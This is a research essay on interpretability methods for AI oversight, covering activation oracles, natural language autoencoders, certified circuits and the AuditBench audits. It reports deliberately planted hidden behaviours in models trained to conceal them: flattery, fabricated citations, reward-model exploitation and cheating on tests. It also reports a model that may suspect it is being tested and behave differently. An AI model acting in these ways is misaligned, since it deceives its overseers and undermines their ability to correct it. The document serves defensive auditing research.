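An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer any question about an activation. *Activation Oracles* describes training that combines conversations about activations, classification tasks, and predicting the text around the point where an activation was recorded. The last task needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers.

One demonstration used a model trained to play a version of the game Taboo. The model had to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named both the goal of the game and the word. Since the model never said the word, the oracle could not have copied it from the conversation. But the model's hints might have been enough for any reader to guess "tree", so the oracle, like LIT, should be compared with a model that sees only the text.

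*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that this problem makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once. These changes may make oracles more accurate, but a higher score on questions that can be answered from the text would still not show where the answers came from.

The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one case, an oracle given a question about how to bypass electronic locks invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They acknowledge that their training recipe was minimal. More generally, they worry that an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question, for example when a researcher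 asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian. A verbalizer that receives no question cannot guess in this way.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* into a rebuilt activation *R*(*z*). Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between *h* and *R*(*z*):

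*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Both models start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor includes only the earlier layers. Before the main training, they train on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

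where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After practising on the summaries, the autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

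Training did not make confabulations rarer, and they were more common among details than among general themes. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

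For the refused applicant, an analyst should therefore give more weight to "credit application with missed payments" than to a single mention of a mortgage, especially if the missed-payments claim recurs from token to token. These error rates come from claims about the input, which the researchers could check against the text. The same patterns may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which an overseer most wants to know about.

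### Why good reconstruction does not make each sentence true

Suppose a verbalizer writes "debt" whenever an activation represents late payments, and "late payments" whenever it represents debt. If the reconstructor swaps the words back, it can rebuild every activation perfectly, even though the description of anyone with only one of the two problems is false. The refused applicant's description happens to be true because she has both. Translating the descriptions into French would not reveal the error, because the French words would be swapped too.

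*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing it. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar method, developed independently by Slava Chalnev, were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

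Starting from sensible summaries makes a systematic swap less likely, but experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, show that the accuracy of the explanations depends heavily on those summaries. In one experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the practice stage. The finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from ordinary summaries. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. The ordinary autoencoder's accuracy had also dropped during the main training, from 21% to that 7.6%.

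Another experiment added to every practice summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and when it does, training does not discourage it.

A false detail can be the most useful part of a description. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* reports that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in one autoencoder's descriptions had no support in the input. Yet replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the variance explained by 0.219, while changing the general topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. If the text mentions Mike and the description mentions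 James, the wrong name may still indicate to the reconstructor that the text contains a man's first name.

The same experimenter then added a reward for names and numbers that appeared in the original text. Over 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers in the descriptions that matched the text rose from 12% to 42%, while the variance explained stayed at about 0.42. In the one model tested, the descriptions could therefore become more accurate about the input without making reconstruction worse. But the reward counts only exact matches, so it encourages the verbalizer to repeat the input text. This makes the description easier to check but no more informative about what the model did with the text.

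When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges faithfulness claim by claim, and requires each claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it. A single score for a whole description doesn't show which sentences contributed to it, so it can't be used to judge each claim.

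### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Verbalizers would be most valuable for revealing things that appear in neither the input nor the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a promising example. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation and added the difference to the model's activation. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction score because it links the description to behaviour. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through the public version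 of the model.

A harder test used competition mathematics. Three open models had to answer without writing any working, and verbalizers described the models' activations from just before the answer. Some descriptions contained plausible steps. For the slope of a line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), one mentioned the right formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. Most were much less coherent, and they did not reliably predict what the model would answer. A verbalizer can recover parts of the problem and guess the answer, so it might also make up the steps between them.

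Such a description can explain a wrong answer convincingly. Gemma was asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, it was looking for a Carmichael number, and 561 is the smallest of these. When the experimenters corrected that part of the description and altered the activation to match, Gemma answered 6.

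Another language model could easily use the question and the wrong answer to guess the mistake that the verbalizer seemed to have found. Across 65 problems, corrections of this kind fixed 11 answers, while corrections taken from unrelated problems fixed 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to change the answer, regardless of the description.

Another test is whether explanations reveal that a model has made something up. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model has to look something up with a broken tool. The researchers keep the cases in which it makes up a result without admitting it, then check whether descriptions of its activations contain phrases such as "mock license records". They don't use this test to compare autoencoders, because the results vary too much with the random seed. If one version exposes a fabrication and another misses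 it, a developer can't yet conclude that the first is better.

Comparing two versions of a model can separate what the model has learned from what the text contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original models' activations from those of versions trained to play Taboo. Both versions can read the same text, so the subtraction should remove much of what they share and leave what the extra training added. The autoencoder's descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. Training the autoencoder further on such differences improved the results, even for models it had not seen during that training.

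The bank could try this after retraining its loan model, by running the old and new versions on the same application and describing the difference between their activations. If the description mentioned the applicant's postcode, that would not prove that the new model uses it, but the regulator would know to change the postcode in the next application she gave the model.

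## Which guarantees still hold when explanations are used for oversight

A regulator who changes the postcode and reruns the model is testing the explanation instead of relying on it. According to premise 6, she could skip the test if the explanation were computed. To skip it safely, she would need a guarantee about the explanation that covers the question she wants to answer.

### Five kinds of guarantee

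| Guarantee | What it establishes | For which inputs | On what assumptions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The procedure returns the same result | The same input again | Same model, settings and random seed | Did the analyst report the result correctly? |
| Axioms | The scores obey stated rules, such as adding up to the change in output | Any input | Somebody has chosen the baseline and the meaning of absence | How does this method divide the output among the features? |
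| Certified stability | Small changes to the data can't reverse the selection of a component | Datasets within a fixed number of changes | Same search method and settings | Could a few different examples have led to the opposite result? |
| Proof about behaviour | The model or circuit always has a stated property | Every input in a defined set | The set includes the cases that matter | Can the model ever do this? |
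| Measured success | The method found a known answer in a certain share of tests | The test cases | Real cases resemble the test cases | How often is this kind of explanation right? |

SHAP's even split for the refused applicant is repeatable and satisfies the axioms, but she can't tell from it whether clearing her late payments would get her the loan. Generated explanations can have some of these guarantees too. A model that runs without randomness repeats its rationale word for word, and testers can measure a verbalizer's success rate just as they can a probe's.

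### Circuits certified against changes in the data

Circuit searches often return a different circuit when the examples change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee against this to any existing search method.

1. Collect examples of the behaviour, such as applications that the bank's model refused.
2. Delete each example with a fixed probability *p*, and run the search on the examples that remain.
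3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions, and count how often the search selects each component or connection.
4. Call the share of random subsets in which the search selects a component its support. If the support is above a threshold τ, certify the component as part of the circuit. If the share of subsets in which the search leaves it out is above τ, certify it as not part of the circuit. Otherwise, abstain.
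5. Report the components certified as part of the circuit.

The 1,000 runs only estimate the true support, so the method uses a cautious estimate that gives 99.9% confidence. The guarantee then covers any combination of up to *r* additions, removals and replacements of examples, where

*r* = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log *p* ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down.

The bound comes from a worst case. In the main image experiments, *p* was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. If someone replaces one example, the deletions remove it in 60% of the random subsets, and there the search runs on the same data as before. Even if the search drops a component in all of the other 40%, a component whose support was above 95% keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. If someone replaces two examples, the deletions remove both in only 36% of subsets, and support could fall to 31%, which is not a majority, so *r* is 1.

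The theorem in *Certified Circuits* is worded more strongly than this. It states that a component certified as part of the circuit will be certified again after any change within the bound. This fails for a search that always selects the debt connection unless the data include one odd application. Without that application, the connection's support is 100%, and the method certifies it. Once someone adds the application, the search selects the connection only in the 60% of subsets that lack it, so the method abstains. The worst case does show that if two analysts' datasets differ by one example, one can't certify a connection as in the circuit while the other certifies it as out, though one may certify a connection on which the other abstains.

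A guarantee that covers a change to one example allows for little variation. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts with replacement, so each new set of 100 would typically have lacked about 37 of the originals. To cover 37 replacements at the same threshold, the method would have to delete 98.4% of the examples each time, leaving the search with one or two prompts. With a larger dataset, it can delete a larger share, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes. But however many changed examples a guarantee covers, it doesn't cover a change of metric or search method.

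The certified circuits were also smaller. On two of the three tasks for GPT-2 small, they reached the same perfect accuracy as ordinary EAP-IG circuits with less than half as many connections. For an image classifier, they identified 95% of photographs correctly with about a third of the components, while the ordinary circuits identified 83% correctly with 70% of the components.

These accuracies are weak evidence of faithfulness. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits weren't reproducing what the model does. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would have scored 100%. The guarantee doesn't concern faithfulness either. A search that ignored the model and returned the same list every time would satisfy it, as it would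 Mahale's filing criterion.

### Proofs that cover every input in a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee something quite different. They take a particular circuit and prove that it agrees with the full model on a whole range of inputs, including ones nobody has tried:

‖*g*(*z*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* in *Z*

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the circuit, δ is the largest difference allowed between their outputs, and *Z* contains every image that differs only slightly from the chosen examples. The proof method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ for any image in *Z*. The search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining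 circuit still satisfies the condition.

The tests used small networks that process images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. All of the resulting circuits had the guarantee, because the search rejects any circuit it can't prove has it. An ordinary search found circuits that matched the model on sampled images, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of them, depending on the task, stayed within the tolerance for every slightly altered image. The proven circuits were only a little larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 for the digits, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

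Hadad and colleagues also prove that some circuits keep working when the values substituted for the rest of the network vary within a range. This addresses the problem with the CircuitKIT circuits, which scored well or badly depending on how the testers filled in the rest of the network.

Even a proof that covers every possible input doesn't single out one circuit. All 85 of the perfect circuits for "exclusive or" would pass.

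A formally sufficient explanation is the same kind of guarantee for features of the input. A set of features *S* is sufficient for the decision on an application *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that has the same values as *x* on *S*

The refused applicant's debts are a sufficient set, and so are her late payments. If she knows that her debts are sufficient, she knows that changing only the rest of her application won't help. To reverse the decision, she has to change at least one feature in every sufficient set, so she has to clear both faults. This proves the sentence "clearing one fault will not help you, clearing both will".

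Such proofs are easy for the bank's simple rule but hard for a large network. With 40 yes-or-no features, checking by trial that a single feature is sufficient could take 2³⁹ runs, or about 550 billion. Verifiers avoid this by analyzing whole ranges of values at once, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models. When applications contain free text, somebody must also define the set of all possible applications before anyone can prove something about it.

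In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs of a model's accuracy by using an explanation of how the model works. They studied small one-layer networks, similar in design to language models, that were trained to pick the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible list establishes its accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 that takes about 16.8 million runs. If an analyst can show that the network mostly attends to the largest number, and can bound how far it departs from this, she can prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation.

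"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of using explanations of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy for them. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to higher proven accuracy. This is an attractive way to test an explanation because a poor one makes the guarantee weaker but not false. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors add up during the computation, which is likely to be worse in a network with many layers.

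In all of these cases, provenance stops mattering once someone has checked the proof, even if the bank's model wrote the claim itself.

### AuditBench

Proofs don't yet cover the models that safety researchers most want to oversee. For those models, the best available guarantee is a record of how often a method finds something that testers have hidden. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is the largest such test so far. It uses copies of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety.

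The models learned each of 14 behaviours either from conversations that demonstrated it or from invented documents that described it. They were then trained not to admit to the behaviour. The milder training used only examples of evasive answers, and the stricter training also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

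Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone. They later found an error in the training data for some of the models, retrained them and repeated the experiments, and the figure changed to 35.5%. In the corrected results, the three best tools used no information from inside the model.

- Text completion lets the target continue a piece of text outside the chat format. With this tool the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time.
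- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, which can reveal what kinds of users appeared in its training. The success rate was 53.2%.
- Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words. The success rate was 51.6%.

In each case, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same tools, it did no better than with chat alone.

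Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools, performing as well as a method that pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with confessing. Sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. On models given the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse on average with the internal tools than with chat alone.

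The comparison isn't quite even, because the SAE and activation oracle tools used activations from 50 general prompts, whereas the prompting tools could try new situations the agent suggested. One of the hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. General prompts are unlikely to trigger this, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find it. With user sampling, the target wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

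Where the internal tools worked, both computed and generated explanations helped. On one type of model, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with SAE features about regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with either of two prompting tools.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

A tool could reveal the hidden behaviour without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues read the agent's investigations and found several reasons for this.

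The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs with the simple version of text completion, the agent never tried it. With simple prefilling, the agent tended to choose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new.

Other tools distracted the agent. One supplied summaries of 50 conversations from an automated safety test that focuses largely on sabotage. After reading them, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The rate was even lower, at 22.3%, with a tool intended to make the target more honest, because the altered target often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the agent followed up on these confessions.

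The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from accurate evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers in the tests. The SAE tool gave the agent a useful clue, returning features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. In another case, summaries described a target that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

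These failures concern the last part of the working definition of "meaningful", that the reader can use the explanation to predict or decide something. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent might do better with the same tools. All the main results also come from one base model, with behaviours that the researchers planted. Behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

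### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

Generated explanations had an advantage in a different audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Invented documents about an Oxford study had taught it that reward models have 52 odd preferences, for example for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

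Researchers first set this challenge for human teams. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave it to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. This suggests that the SAE served mainly to search the incriminating data. An overseer may not know which data to include, so the 2026 audit used an SAE and a natural language autoencoder that were both trained only on general data.

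In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 12% to 15% of the time when it had the natural language autoencoder but no access to the target's training data. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

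The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it inherited the target's information about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the verbalizer's training drew out this information. For this audit, it hardly matters whether "reward model bias" came from the activation or from the inherited weights, because both belong to the target. The difference would matter to the refused applicant, because a verbalizer copied from the bank's model might mention postcodes based on information in its inherited weights, even if postcodes had no effect on her refusal.

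The result also depended on the choice of layer. The team used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced references to particular quirks but not to reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide the choice.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The team changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from inside the model, then adjusted them until the grades matched two researchers' judgements of 22 reports. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a grader, but it means the win rates depend on grading rules that the tools' developers wrote. Even the better auditor failed at least 85% of the time on the one model tested. When an auditor could search the documents from the target's initial training, it usually found the invented study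 almost at once, and the autoencoder gave it no advantage.

Both audits are evidence against premise 6. In Anthropic's audit, a generated explanation led to the answer more often than the computed one. In *AuditBench*, tools that produced more examples of the model's behaviour without explaining it did better than tools that gave either kind of explanation.

### Checking a description when nobody knows the answer

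Overseers also use verbalizers on questions with no planted answer. During safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model suspected that it was being tested, since it might behave better if it did. Descriptions of the model's activations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a standard programming test, although the model never wrote that it was being tested. They showed such signs in less than 1% of real conversations.

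Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check directly what the model suspected, so they changed things that should affect it. When they rewrote test questions to sound like requests from ordinary users, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed level. Shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested made these signs more common, and shifting them in the opposite direction made them less common. These results support using the descriptions to compare one test with another, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did.

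Sometimes an overseer can confirm a description by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples combined a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which gave them evidence beyond the descriptions themselves.

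### What explanations do to human readers

Premise 6 is that an overseer with a good explanation will make better judgements. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 people who had finished secondary school. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and had to decide which were correct. Half of the answers were correct. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

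| What the group saw with each answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The table therefore doesn't really support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. False trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. The study draws the same conclusion about one-sided arguments, and it fits them better because they increased acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

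Arguments for and against were the only addition that clearly improved the results in both columns, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance.

Attributions have a mixed record with human readers as well. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked people to use attributions to spot defective image classifiers. Participants mostly failed and judged the classifiers by their predictions instead. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone.

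Lukassen and colleagues tested a combination that some banks might use, in which a language model turns SHAP scores into prose. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. In one task, these readers saw a forecast of a household's electricity use and estimated how far off it was by choosing one of four ranges. They chose correctly 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the forecaster's general error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the prose.

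This was a hard test for any explanation, because SHAP scores describe what produced a forecast, not how wrong it is. Always picking the most common range would have given the right answer in 29 of the 60 cases (48%), better than the readers did with any combination of information. More worryingly, on unusual inputs where the forecaster was unreliable, the prose made the readers less likely to notice the problem. A bank's customer may react differently from GPT-4o, but a fluent account of an unreliable decision could reassure her too.

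Readers may also be poor judges of where an explanation came from. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which DeepSeek R1 wrote while working out the answers, and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model wrote after the answers were finished.
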